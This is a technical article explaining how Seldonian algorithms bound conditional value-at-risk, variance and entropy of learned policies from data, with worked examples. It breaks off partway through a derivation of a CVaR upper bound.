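# High-confidence bounds on tail risk, variance and entropy as constraints on learned policies

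## What is a high-confidence constraint on a policy's behaviour?

A high-confidence constraint is a condition that a learning algorithm must satisfy, with a probability fixed in advance, before it may return what it has learned. The condition limits some quantity that describes behaviour, such as how often a system causes a harm or how bad its worst outcomes are. The true value of this quantity is unknown, so the algorithm may return a result only if a sample of data gives strong enough evidence that the quantity is within its limit. Most work on such constraints concerns averages, including the frequency of an unwanted event. Conditional value-at-risk, variance and entropy are harder to bound from data because they depend on more of the distribution than its centre.

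### Policies, runs and costs

A policy is the rule by which a learned system chooses an action in each situation. The rule is usually random, meaning that it gives each available action a probability and the system draws one accordingly. A run (also called an episode, trajectory or history) is one use of the policy from start to finish. The cost of a run is a number that scores it, with larger numbers being worse. Much of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains policies by trial and error, instead scores runs by a return, for which larger is better. Changing the sign of a return turns it into a cost.

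*Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, *Science*, 2019) uses the treatment of type 1 diabetes as an example. The policy is a bolus calculator, which tells a person how much insulin to inject before a meal, and a run is one day in a metabolic simulator. Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia, or dangerously low blood sugar, so one natural cost is the amount of low blood sugar during the day. This cost varies from day to day under the same calculator, so a policy has a probability distribution of costs rather than a single cost.

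Data are on-policy if the policy being judged produced them and off-policy if another policy did. UMass' *Advanced Topics*, part of a tutorial from the University of Massachusetts group behind the 2019 paper, explains why this matters more for policies than for ordinary prediction. A new formula for predicting students' grades can be tested on old student records, because the records would have been the same whatever the formula. But a new insulin rule would have changed the doses the person injected and what happened to them afterwards. Off-policy methods correct for this with importance weights, which count each old run for more or less depending on how probable it is under the new policy. These methods matter in practice because old data are often all that is available. For example, Seldonian ML's *Tutorial H*, a guide to the software toolkit for these methods, has the user supply the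 observations, actions and rewards of past episodes.

### The Seldonian requirement

Thomas and colleagues call their approach Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. Its core is one line:

Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here D is the data set, a is the learning algorithm, and a(D) is the policy the algorithm returns when run on D. The function g measures undesirable behaviour, and a policy is acceptable exactly when g is zero or less. For example, to keep the average cost at most 10, one sets g to the average cost minus 10. The failure probability δ is the largest acceptable chance that the algorithm returns a policy that breaks the limit. A user with several limits can give each its own g and δ.

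In the line, only D is random, and it includes any random numbers that the algorithm uses. Fixing D therefore fixes the policy, which either meets the limit or does not. The probability means that if one collected many complete data sets and trained a policy on each, at most roughly a fraction δ of the policies would break the limit.

The requirement applies to the algorithm as a whole, including its search through policies. Thomas and colleagues reject the more natural wording, that a particular policy is safe with probability 1 − δ, because for a fixed policy the probability is either 0 or 1. They also reject admitting every policy in which the data give enough confidence, because each such judgement may be wrong with probability δ, and searching through many policies makes it more likely that one will look safe by luck. With N policies, the chance of returning a bad one can be as high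 as Nδ, capped at 1, so twenty policies at δ = 0.05 are enough to reach the cap.

g often contains a second probability, which is easy to confuse with δ. In one example from the paper's supplement, g ≤ 0 means that a tumour classifier misses a malignant tumour with probability at most 0.1%. That limit applies to the finished classifier, while δ describes how often the training procedure would produce a classifier that exceeds it. Similarly, when a limit on the worst 5% of outcomes holds with 95% confidence, the 5% of outcomes and the 5% chance that the limit fails are separate quantities.

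The more usual way to discourage bad behaviour is to add a weighted penalty to the objective. Thomas and colleagues tried this on a synthetic hiring problem, where the aim was to keep the average gap in prediction error between two groups below 0.1. The smallest weight that worked was about 4.9, and finding it took far more data than a user would have. A limit of 0.1 is at least in units that the user understands. In the supplement, they also discuss risk-sensitive methods, which penalise variance or conditional value-at-risk in the objective, and observe that the standard ones typically give no practical guarantee about the policies they return. High-confidence constraints would turn those penalties into tested limits.

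### Split, search and test

The simplest algorithm that meets the requirement has few parts, and UMass' *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm* sets them out.

1. Split the data into candidate data and safety data. Thomas and colleagues put 20% into the former and 80% into the latter in their regression algorithms.
2. Use the candidate data alone to choose one policy, the candidate policy. The search looks for good performance, and it also tries to anticipate which policies will pass the next step.
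3. Run the safety test. From the safety data alone, compute an upper bound on g for the candidate, by a method that gives too low a value with probability at most δ.
4. If the upper bound is zero or less, return the candidate. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

The algorithm errs only if the candidate's true g is above zero but the computed bound is zero or less. The bound is then below the true value, which happens with probability at most δ. This guarantee holds however the search chose the candidate, as long as the search never used the safety data. A poor search only lowers performance and causes more refusals.

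The data are split because testing several policies on the same data gives a bad one more chances to pass. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015), a forerunner of the framework, gives the smallest case: if two policies are tested on the same data and either can be returned if it passes, the error rate can reach 2δ. Holding data back for a single test of a single policy avoids this. If there are only a few candidates, one can instead test them all on the full data and require higher confidence for each test. The diabetes algorithm did this by dividing δ by the number of candidates plus one (the extra share covers the bound on the existing treatment). Over 200 simulated trials, it never changed the treatment in a way that increased low blood sugar, whereas a comparison algorithm without the constraint often did, even though its objective penalised low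 blood sugar. The constrained algorithm began to find improvements with one to five months of data. The trials used a simulator and a small set of simple policies, and the authors present the work as a proof of principle.

What the bound in step 3 looks like depends on g. When g is an average minus a limit, the standard tool is Hoeffding's inequality. Take n independent draws of a quantity whose possible values span a known range of width b. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

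true mean ≤ sample mean + b √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

Suppose a policy is allowed to cause a bad outcome in at most 5% of runs, and the safety data are 8,000 on-policy runs of the candidate. Each run scores 1 if the bad outcome occurred and 0 if not, so b = 1. At δ = 0.05, the added margin is 0.0137. If 3.5% of the runs went badly, the upper bound is 4.87% and the algorithm returns the policy. If 4% went badly, the bound is 5.37% and it returns No Solution Found, even though the best estimate is below the 5% limit.

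Student's t-test, which uses the sample's standard deviation instead of the range, would give an upper bound of about 4.36% in the second case, and the policy would pass. But the test assumes that the sample mean follows a normal distribution, which is only approximately true. Its coverage is therefore approximate and becomes exact only in the limit of infinite data, whereas Hoeffding's inequality has guaranteed coverage, failing at most a δ fraction of the time at every sample size. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm that relies on an assumption like the t-test's quasi-Seldonian, and the diabetes algorithm is one. In 2015 Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh compared the two kinds of bound by computing 95% lower bounds on the mean of a skewed distribution from between 20 and 2,000 samples. Their guaranteed bound was never wrong in 100,000 trials, so it was much more conservative than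 the permitted 5% error rate required. The t-test's error rate started below 5% and rose towards it as the number of samples increased. They add that for other distributions the t-test's error rate can exceed the permitted rate.

No Solution Found is a valid output, and the definition counts it as satisfying every constraint. If a policy is already in use, it can be kept. If a new decision has to be made anyway, Thomas and colleagues concede that the formulation may not be viable. The output doesn't show whether there was too little data or the constraints were impossible to satisfy together. UMass also warns that the next attempt needs entirely new safety data, because reusing the old data gives a policy that violates the constraints another chance to pass by luck.

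Because refusals count as successes, the requirement limits how often the algorithm returns a bad policy across all the data sets it might receive, but not the share of bad policies among those it returns. If a search produced only bad candidates, the test could still pass one in twenty of them at δ = 0.05 without violating the guarantee, and every policy returned would be bad. How much confidence a pass justifies therefore depends partly on how good the candidates usually are.

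*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) still uses this scheme, applying the same split and the same kind of test to language models trained on human preference judgements. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the solution it returns but cannot regulate one that another algorithm has already trained.

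### Carrying intervals through a formula

Many constraints are more complicated than a single average minus a limit. For example, a user may want two groups of patients to have similar average costs, but the absolute difference between two averages has no simple unbiased estimator, so Hoeffding's inequality cannot be applied directly. The 2019 classification algorithm handles such cases with base variables, which are simple quantities that have confidence intervals available, such as the average cost in each group. The user writes g as a formula in the base variables, and the algorithm carries the intervals through the formula one operation at a time.

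If the two averages are allowed to differ by at most 1, g is their absolute difference minus 1. With δ = 0.05, each of the two intervals gets half of that failure probability, 0.025, so both hold at once with probability at least 0.95.

| Quantity | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost, group A | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Average cost, group B | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| A minus B | −0.5 | 0.8 |
| Absolute value of the difference | 0 | 0.8 |
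| g (subtract 1) | −1 | −0.2 |

The upper bound on the difference is the largest value of A minus the smallest of B, and the lower bound is the smallest value of A minus the largest of B. This range spans zero, so the absolute difference lies between 0 and 0.8. The upper end for g is therefore −0.2, and the policy passes. If the interval for group A instead ran from 1.7 to 2.9, with the same midpoint, the difference could be as large as 1.1. The upper end for g would then be 0.1, and the policy would fail only because there was less data on group A.

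This method is general but conservative, because it assumes that every base variable takes the worst value in its interval at once. It is useful here because a base variable need not be an average. According to UMass, users could add any quantity for which they can compute a confidence interval, even one that may have no unbiased estimator. An interval for conditional value-at-risk would therefore require no change to the search or the test.

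### Tail risk, variance and entropy

Let X be the cost of a run. Choose a tail fraction α, the share of worst outcomes that is of interest, for example 0.05. The value-at-risk (VaR) is the cost at which the worst α fraction of outcomes begins; formally, it is the smallest cost that a run exceeds with probability at most α. The conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average cost over that worst fraction. An equivalent definition needs no prior knowledge of where the tail starts:

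CVaR = the minimum over x of { x + E[(X − x)⁺] / α }

Here (X − x)⁺ is the amount by which X exceeds x, or zero if it does not, and E is the expected value. The VaR is always one of the values of x that give the minimum.

Suppose a policy has twenty equally probable outcomes, of which seventeen have a cost of 1 and the others have costs of 5, 8 and 20. The average cost is 2.5. With α = 0.1, the tail consists of the two worst outcomes, so the VaR is 5 and the CVaR is the average of 8 and 20, which is 14. The second definition gives the same CVaR. At x = 5 the excesses are 3 and 15, so the expected excess over all twenty outcomes is 18/20 = 0.9, and 5 + 0.9/0.1 = 14. Setting x to 3 or 10 instead gives 15.

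In papers that work with returns, the bad tail is the lower one. For instance, *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (Chandak, Niekum and colleagues, 2021) defines CVaR as an average over the lowest returns, which becomes the definition above when the sign of the returns is flipped.

Variance is the average squared distance of the cost from its mean. For the twenty outcomes it is about 19, and the one outcome with a cost of 20 accounts for four fifths of it.

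Entropy, −Σ p ln p, measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. It is zero when one possibility is certain and largest when all are equally probable. The term refers to two quantities here. Policy entropy applies the formula to the action probabilities in a given situation and averages the result over situations. A policy that always picks the same action scores 0, and one that always tosses a fair coin between two actions scores ln 2, about 0.69. Outcome entropy applies the formula to the probabilities of a run's results, and is about 0.59 in the example. Changing the worst outcome from 20 to 20,000 would raise the CVaR from 14 to 10,004 but leave the outcome entropy unchanged, because the formula does not include the sizes of the outcomes.

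To enforce a maximum CVaR or variance, the test needs an upper bound on that quantity. A constraint meant to preserve variety sets a minimum entropy, so g is that minimum minus the entropy, and the test needs a lower bound on the entropy.

### Bounding a whole distribution

VaR, CVaR, variance and outcome entropy all depend on the whole distribution of costs, so one way to bound them is to bound that distribution first. Its cumulative distribution function (CDF), F(v), is the probability that the cost is at most v. The empirical CDF, F̂(v), is the fraction of sampled runs with cost at most v.

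At any single v Hoeffding's inequality already applies, because F(v) is the mean of a quantity that is 1 when the cost is at most v and 0 otherwise. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, with the sharp constant that Massart later proved, covers every v at once. For n independent runs of the same policy and δ no larger than one half, with probability at least 1 − δ,

F(v) ≥ F̂(v) − √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ) for all v

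With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.0122. If 95% of the sampled runs have a cost of at most 40, then we can say with 95% confidence that at least 93.78% of all runs of that policy do too, and that the corresponding bounds at every other cost threshold hold at the same time. Hoeffding's inequality gives the same margin for a single threshold, so covering all of them does not widen it.

For a band with both a lower and an upper curve, *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025) uses the two-sided form, which replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(2/δ) and raises the margin to 0.0136. The inequality also holds for CDFs with jumps, as *Learning with CVaR-based feedback under potentially heavy tails* (2020) notes, so it covers costs that take only a few distinct values. Off-policy data are harder to handle because the runs are weighted and no longer count equally.

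Such a confidence band gives a bound on any property of the distribution. Chandak and colleagues describe how to compute the bound by finding the CDF inside the band with the largest CVaR, the largest variance or the smallest entropy. If the true CDF is in the band, its CVaR or variance can be no larger than the value found, and its entropy can be no smaller. All bounds obtained this way are correct together whenever the band is correct, so a user can impose several limits without dividing δ among them. Thomas and Learned-Miller's 2019 bounds on CVaR also rest on the DKW inequality, according to *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025). This method does not bound policy entropy, because policy entropy is a property of the action probabilities and not of the costs.

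The Seldonian tutorial from UMass lists among its closing open problems whether confidence intervals on quantities "like CVaR, variance, and entropy" could make new interfaces and behavioural constraints possible. The preceding question is whether tighter intervals would let algorithms reach the same performance with less data. The tutorial does not specify which kind of entropy it means.

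## What do limits on tail risk, variance and entropy catch that a limit on the average misses?

A limit on the average cost lets good runs make up for bad ones. A policy can meet it and still cause an occasional disaster, as long as the disasters are rare enough or the other runs cheap enough. Consider four policies, each with an average cost of exactly 1:

- A always costs 1.
- B costs 100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise 0.
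- C costs 0 or 2 with equal probability.
- D costs −98 (a large gain) with probability 0.01 and otherwise 2.

| Policy | Mean | VaR (α = 0.05) | CVaR (α = 0.05) | Variance | Outcome entropy (nats) | Probability of a cost above 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 20 | 99 | 0.056 | 0.01 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.693 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 2 | 99 | 0.056 | 0 |

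For B, the worst 5% of runs consist of the 1% that cost 100 and another 4% that cost 0, so the CVaR is 20. B and D have the same variance because each has an outcome 99 away from the mean with probability 0.01 and an outcome 1 away with probability 0.99, which gives 0.01 × 99² + 0.99 × 1² = 99. Squaring removes the sign of each deviation, so the variance doesn't show whether the rare outcome was a disaster or a windfall. B and D also have the same outcome entropy, −0.01 ln 0.01 − 0.99 ln 0.99 = 0.056.

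A limit of 1 on the mean admits all four policies. A limit of 5 on the CVaR rules out only B, while a limit of 5 on the variance rules out both B and D. A limit of 0.1 on outcome entropy admits B and rules out only C, whose cost never exceeds 2. Outcome entropy therefore ranks B and C in the wrong order for guarding against disasters.

Yang (2023) argues in *Risk Aversion and Guided Exploration in Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that even a very low limit on expected cost leaves the tail uncontrolled, and that it is hard to say how far to lower the limit. This is slightly too strong when costs cannot be negative, because the worst α fraction of runs can then account for at most the whole mean, so the CVaR is at most the mean divided by α. At α = 0.05, the CVaR can still be twenty times the mean, as it is for B. Guaranteeing a CVaR of at most 5 this way would require limiting the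 mean to 0.25, which would also rule out the harmless A and C. If costs can be negative, no limit on the mean is low enough, because large gains in other runs can offset any costs in the tail.

Yang also points out that many limits are physical. An electric car can use only as much electricity on a trip as its battery holds, and a car whose average use is within that limit can still run out of charge on many trips.

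### Tail risk and coherence

CVaR suits harms that are rare and vary in size. Chandak and colleagues name automated healthcare as an application where it is more appropriate than the mean. The main theoretical argument for it is that it is coherent, meaning that it satisfies four conditions that Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath proposed in 1999 for measuring financial risk. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, apply these conditions to robots. They imagine an agency that certifies robots and makes each owner deposit enough money to cover what the robot may cost. The risk is the size of the deposit, and a sensible agency would follow these rules:

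- **Monotonicity.** If one robot costs at least as much as another whatever happens, its deposit is at least as large.
- **Translation invariance.** A fixed extra cost raises the deposit by exactly that amount.
- **Positive homogeneity.** Doubling every cost doubles the deposit.
- **Subadditivity.** The deposit for two robots together is no larger than the sum of their separate deposits, since one may do well when the other does badly.

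CVaR follows all four rules, but VaR breaks the last. In an example from *Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2015), two investments each have a CVaR of 800 at α = 0.05, and holding both has a CVaR of 1,000, below the sum of 1,600. These figures fit two investments that each lose 1,000 with probability 0.04, but never at the same time. Each would then have a VaR of 0, because its chance of a loss is below 5%, but the pair would have a VaR of 1,000, because its chance of a loss is 8%. An agency that used VaR would ask for no deposit on either investment alone and 1,000 on the pair. *Expected Shortfall*, whose title is another name for CVaR, treats subadditivity as the key test of a risk measure, one that any sensible set of conditions must include.

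VaR also doesn't measure how bad the tail is. Majumdar and Pavone compare a robot whose loss is 1, 2 or 3 with one whose loss is 1, 1.99 or ten billion, with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 in both cases. At α = 0.3 the VaR is 2 for the first robot and 1.99 for the second, so minimising VaR would select the second despite its 0.2 probability of losing ten billion. They note that banking supervisors replaced VaR with CVaR in their market risk rules in 2014.

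Coherence also gives some protection against wrong probabilities. Any coherent risk measure equals the highest average cost over some set of probability distributions. For CVaR, this set contains every distribution that makes no outcome more than 1/α times as probable as before. At α = 0.05 the factor is 20, so the chance of B's disaster could rise from 0.01 to 0.20, which gives an average cost of 20 again. A limit on CVaR therefore also limits the mean cost, even if outcomes are up to 1/α times as probable as estimated.

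The four conditions do not matter equally when deciding whether to accept a single policy. Monotonicity clearly matters, since a test should not reject one policy and accept another that is at least as costly in every circumstance. Subadditivity matters mainly when several systems or tasks run side by side. Majumdar and Pavone themselves ask whether it should apply to low-level control. A humanoid robot may have one cost for leaning and another for looking the wrong way, but it cannot do the two tasks separately, so it is unclear what spreading the risk between them would mean.

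CVaR ignores everything outside the tail. A policy that always costs 2 has the same CVaR as C, although C costs nothing half the time. The usual reply to this objection is that the algorithm still looks for a low average cost among the policies that satisfy the constraint. One can also combine CVaRs at different tail fractions. Majumdar and Pavone cite a theorem that any risk measure that meets the four conditions and two more is a weighted average of CVaRs at different values of α, where α = 1 gives the ordinary mean.

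CVaR also averages within the tail. A policy that costs 20 with probability 0.05 has the same CVaR as B, and so does one that costs 100,000 with probability 0.00001. If the difference between these policies matters, the user needs an α smaller than 0.05 or a second limit.

### Plans that change during a run

A plan chosen for its CVaR at the start of a run may no longer look best halfway through. This objection has attracted the most technical work. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) gives a small example with α = 0.1. The version below converts the paper's returns to costs by reversing their signs, then adds 2 to every cost to avoid negative numbers, which leaves the comparisons unchanged.

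The run ends at a cost of 0 with probability 0.9. Otherwise it reaches a fork, where the system can accept a certain cost of 2 or gamble on a cost of 1 with probability 0.9 and 4 with probability 0.1. At the start, the worst 10% of runs are those that will reach the fork. Their average cost is 1.3 if the system gambles and 2 if it does not, so gambling is the better plan. But at the fork, the worst 10% of the gamble's outcomes have a cost of 4. A system that recalculates the CVaR there with the same α will drop its plan and take the certain cost of 2.

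This is called time inconsistency. *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (2011) describes the general case, in which a decision-maker can judge Y riskier than Z in every situation that may arise tomorrow and still judge Z riskier than Y today. Majumdar and Pavone show that it can also affect whether a policy is acceptable. For instance, suppose α = 2/3, the limit is 0, and a run leads with equal probability to one of two situations. In one the cost is certain to be 0, and in the other it is 20, −20 or −20 with equal probability. The CVaR is 0 in both situations, so the policy passes in each. From the start, however, the four worst of the six equally probable outcomes are 20, 0, 0 and 0, so the CVaR is 5 and the policy fails.

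Precommitment, one of the two main remedies, keeps the original plan by changing the tail fraction α as the run unfolds. At the fork above, α rises from 0.1 to 1, because every outcome there belongs to the original tail. The system then compares plain averages and gambles as planned. However, the best action can depend on earlier events in the run as well as on the current situation, as *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) explains. A single policy of this kind may also be unable to serve users with different attitudes to risk. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) constructs a problem in which being optimal for initial tail fractions of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 would require three different actions in the same state at the same adjusted tail fraction.

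The alternative is nested CVaR, which calculates the CVaR of the last step, then the CVaR of that result one step earlier, and so on back to the start. Majumdar and Pavone recommend this kind of measure for sequential decisions because it is time-consistent, but they concede that it is harder to interpret. The result is no longer the average cost of the worst α fraction of runs. Nested CVaR can also make the system extremely cautious. Gagne and Dayan extend their example so that three further unlucky steps after the fork, each with probability 0.1, lead to a cost of 7. Only one run in 10,000 ends this way, but nested CVaR carries the 7 back through each step, so the system chooses a guaranteed cost of 6 instead.

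They also compared the approaches in a simulated grid where the reward was 3 for reaching the goal, −2 for quitting and −15 for falling into lava. At α = 0.18, the precommitted system headed for the goal from every square, including those next to the lava. The system that recalculated CVaR with a fixed α set out for the goal but turned back if it was knocked off course. The nested system quit at once. At higher and lower values of α, the three behaved more alike.

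*Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) starts instead from a given policy and constructs nested risk measures under which that policy is time-consistent.

Time inconsistency is less of a problem for a safety test than for planning. The test evaluates a fixed policy, and its runs already include whatever the policy does at later decision points. But if the system replans during a run, or a supervisor intervenes because of a new risk calculation, the behaviour in use is no longer the behaviour that passed the test.

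### Variance and predictability

A limit on variance is for users who need similar outcomes from run to run. Chandak, Shankar and Thomas (2021) argue in *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation* that a guarantee on the mean might not be enough when the stakes are high. They list medical treatment, robotics, recommendation systems and autonomous driving as areas where consistent outcomes may matter.

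Low variance also limits how far the CVaR can exceed the mean. For a given mean and variance, the CVaR is at most the mean plus the standard deviation times √((1 − α)/α). With a mean of 1, a variance of 1 and α = 0.05, this bound is about 5.4. Limiting both the mean and the variance therefore gives some protection against disasters. The limit on the mean is essential because a policy whose cost is always 1,000 has zero variance.

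Hamel (2018), in *Monetary Measures of Risk*, objects that variance weighs gains and losses symmetrically, which is undesirable in a measure of financial risk. This is why D fails a variance limit. Penalizing variance can even lead to choosing the worse policy. Majumdar and Pavone compare two controllers under four equally probable disturbances. The first has costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the second has costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first has a lower cost under one disturbance and the same cost under the others, but its mean plus variance is higher, at 3.75 against 3.4375. A variance limit of 1 would also reject the first controller, whose variance is 1.25, and accept the second, whose variance is 0.6875.

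How serious this is depends on why the user wants the limit. If people have to plan around the system, an unexpectedly good run can be nearly as disruptive as a bad one, so it is reasonable to count both. If the user is worried about harm, variance is the wrong quantity to limit, and they could limit CVaR or the semi-deviation instead. The semi-deviation counts only deviations on the worse side of the mean, and is 9.9 for B and about 1 for D.

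### Ceilings and floors on policy entropy

The table of costs does not determine policy entropy. B's policy entropy is 0 if it always takes the same action and accidents happen 1% of the time. It is 0.056 if B faces a single choice and picks a disastrous action 1% of the time.

The argument for a ceiling on entropy is that it makes behavior more consistent. Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, observe that ordinary training gives a robot no reason to move predictably, and often pushes it to act at random so that it explores. This can be unsafe when people or other robots have to anticipate its movements. They measure predictability by the entropy rate, which is how uncertain the next state is given the past, averaged over a long run. The entropy rate includes randomness in the surroundings as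 well as in the robot's choices, so a ceiling on policy entropy controls only part of it. They do not claim that predictability is always desirable, and their method trades it off against reward with an adjustable weight instead of imposing a limit.

A floor on entropy instead preserves randomness, which helps a system to explore during training. Maximum-entropy methods, which reward randomness, often cope better with disturbances. A floor could also counter the loss of variety in language-model training. But *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) shows that rewarding entropy can lead a system to choose worse actions. In the paper's toy problem, half of the possible first actions lead to a good state and half to a bad one. In the good state, a tenth of the action range earns a reward of 1 and the rest earns −20. In the bad state, every action earns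 −1. A system does best if it goes to the good state and acts precisely. The maximum-entropy algorithm learned to go to the bad state, because there it could act completely at random and collect the entropy bonus. A standard algorithm without the maximum-entropy objective learned the right choice. The paper reports a similar pattern with a simulated quadrotor, where the maximum-entropy algorithm learned under simplified dynamics but always failed under realistic ones.

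These results concern a bonus, but an entropy floor can cause similar trouble. Suppose a situation offers two actions, one safe and one disastrous. A floor of 0.1 nats there forces the policy to choose the disastrous action about 2% of the time. A floor on the average entropy over all situations is less harmful because the policy can confine its randomness to situations where it does not matter, but the floor doesn't ensure that it will.

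A separate reason to set a floor on entropy is to keep later data informative. Data from today's policy may be needed to evaluate its successor, but they contain no information about the reward from actions the policy never chose (*Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies*, 2022). The extreme case is a policy with no randomness. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) reports that existing estimators fail drastically on data from such policies, and it develops a remedy that relies on randomness in users' clicks instead. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) describes the resulting conflict for a company. The policy that collects the data should perform well for the real users it serves, but its data should also be useful for evaluating later policies, which the company may not know yet.

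Entropy is an indirect way to meet this need. With ten actions, a policy that spreads its choices evenly over nine and never takes the tenth has an entropy of ln 9, which is 95% of the maximum. Its data would still be useless for judging a successor that relies on the tenth action. In their off-policy work, Chandak and colleagues assume that the old policy gave at least some minimum probability to every action the new one might take. Requiring a minimum probability for each action would ensure this directly.

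A more basic problem is that entropy does not depend on what the actions do, so neither a ceiling nor a floor on entropy can replace a limit on harm. A policy that takes a disastrous action 99% of the time has the same entropy as one that takes it 1% of the time.

### The simpler alternative: limit the probability of a bad event

Often the user can just label the bad outcomes, as in an interface UMass describes. The constraint can then limit their probability to a chosen value, or require that they be no more frequent under the new policy than under the current one. For the four policies, one could label any cost above 10 as bad and allow it in at most 0.5% of runs. This rules out B and admits the other three, as the CVaR limit of 5 does.

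As with the earlier 5% limit on bad outcomes, this probability is a mean of zeros and ones however large the costs are, so it is much easier to bound than CVaR. If none of 598 independent runs of a policy goes badly, we can be 95% confident that the probability of a bad run is below 0.5%, because if it were 0.5% or higher, the chance of seeing no bad runs would be under 5%. The same 598 runs put no upper limit on the CVaR unless the largest possible cost is known. Even if no run can cost more than 1,000, unseen disasters in 0.5% of runs could raise the CVaR at α = 0.05 by as much as 100.

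The labels leave out severity. If B's disaster cost 10,000 instead of 100, the probability of a bad run would still be 1%, but the CVaR would rise from 20 to 2,000. A limit on how often costs exceed a threshold in effect limits the VaR, so it also ignores how far costs exceed that threshold. Majumdar and Pavone therefore consider limits on probability suitable for yes-or-no events such as collisions, but not where a range of costs matters.

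CVaR is therefore worth the extra data when bad outcomes differ greatly in size and the policy can influence how bad they get. An insulin policy, for example, might cause no more episodes of low blood sugar than before but make them much more severe. The costs must also be on a scale that the user trusts. Majumdar and Pavone require costs in money because a CVaR calculated from arbitrary scores is also arbitrary. Where no such scale exists, a user can set a separate limit for each grade of harm, such as at most 1% of runs with any injury and at most 0.01% with a serious one. This captures part of what CVaR measures and keeps every constraint a limit on a mean, but the smallest limits still take a great many runs to verify.

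## How can conditional value-at-risk be bounded from samples?

Suppose we have n independent runs of a single policy, none of which were used to choose it. The obvious estimate of the policy's CVaR is the sample CVaR, the average of the worst αn costs in the sample. Equivalently, it is the minimum over x of x plus the sample average of (X − x)⁺/α. On average this estimate is slightly too low, because x is chosen to minimize the expression on the same sample. Enforcing a limit on CVaR requires an upper bound, so every method adds a margin to the estimate. The methods differ in the size of the margin and in what the user must know about the costs beforehand.

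To compare the bounds, suppose that out of 10,000 runs, 9,000 have a loss of 0, 800 have a loss of 10 and 200 have a loss of 50, and that no run can have a loss above 100. With α = 0.05, the tail is the worst 500 runs, of which 200 have a loss of 50 and 300 have a loss of 10, so the sample CVaR is 26. The failure probability δ is 0.05 for every bound.

### Brown's bounds

The earliest bounds of this kind come from Brown (2007), in *Large deviations bounds for estimating conditional value-at-risk*. Let a be the smallest possible cost and b the largest. Each of the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

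CVaR ≤ sample CVaR + (b − a) √( 5 ln(3/δ) / (αn) )

CVaR ≥ sample CVaR − ((b − a)/α) √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

In the example the upper margin is 20.2 and the lower margin 24.5, so the upper bound is 46.2 and the lower bound 1.5.

The upper margin is roughly what Hoeffding's inequality would give for the average of the αn runs in the tail, so it grows like 1/√α as the tail fraction shrinks. The lower margin grows faster, like 1/α. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (Mhammedi, Guedj and Williamson, 2020) reports that Wang and Gao (2010) fixed this and obtained the "correct" dependence on α on both sides, although their proof still needs both a and b. The improvement does not affect a test of whether CVaR is below a set maximum, which uses only the upper bound. It matters if a new policy must have no higher CVaR than the current one, because that test also needs a lower bound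 on the current policy's CVaR.

In general, no method can improve on the error's 1/√α dependence on α. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (Wang, Kallus and Sun, 2023) proves this with two reward distributions that are hard to tell apart. For example, suppose one policy has cost b in 5% of runs, another has cost b in 4.5%, and both have zero cost otherwise. At α = 0.05 their CVaRs are b and 0.9b, so a difference of half a percentage point in frequency changes CVaR by a tenth of the cost range. More generally, a CVaR difference of d, as a fraction of b, corresponds to a frequency difference of αd. With n runs, the sampling error of that frequency is about √(α/n), so we can only detect CVaR differences larger than about 1/√(αn).

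Brown's upper bound also requires a continuous distribution, in which no single cost has positive probability. Wang and colleagues note that an exploration algorithm based on Brown's inequality loses its guarantee for yes-or-no rewards. The example above violates this requirement too, because 90% of its runs cost exactly 0. We can fix this by adding a tiny random amount, say between 0 and 0.001, to every cost. This makes the distribution continuous and can only raise the CVaR, so an upper bound for the altered costs is valid for the original ones.

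### Lowering the empirical CDF

*Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk* (Thomas and Learned-Miller, 2019) instead starts from the DKW inequality, which bounds the whole distribution with margin ε = √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ). The upper bound takes four steps.

1. Sort the costs from smallest to largest, Z₁ ≤ … ≤ Zₙ, and draw the empirical CDF, which rises by 1/n at each of them.
2. Lower the curve by ε, stopping at zero. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true CDF is nowhere below the lowered curve.
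3. The lowered curve only reaches 1 − ε at the largest observed cost. The remaining probability ε must go somewhere, and the worst place for it is the largest possible cost, b.
4. Calculate the CVaR of the resulting distribution. Since it puts at least as much probability above every cost threshold as the true distribution does, its CVaR is at least as large as the true one.

With Zₙ₊₁ = b, the result is

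CVaR ≤ b − (1/α) Σᵢ (Zᵢ₊₁ − Zᵢ) ( i/n − ε − (1 − α) )⁺, summed over i = 1, …, n

This formula hides what the method does to the data. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* rewrites it for α > ε as

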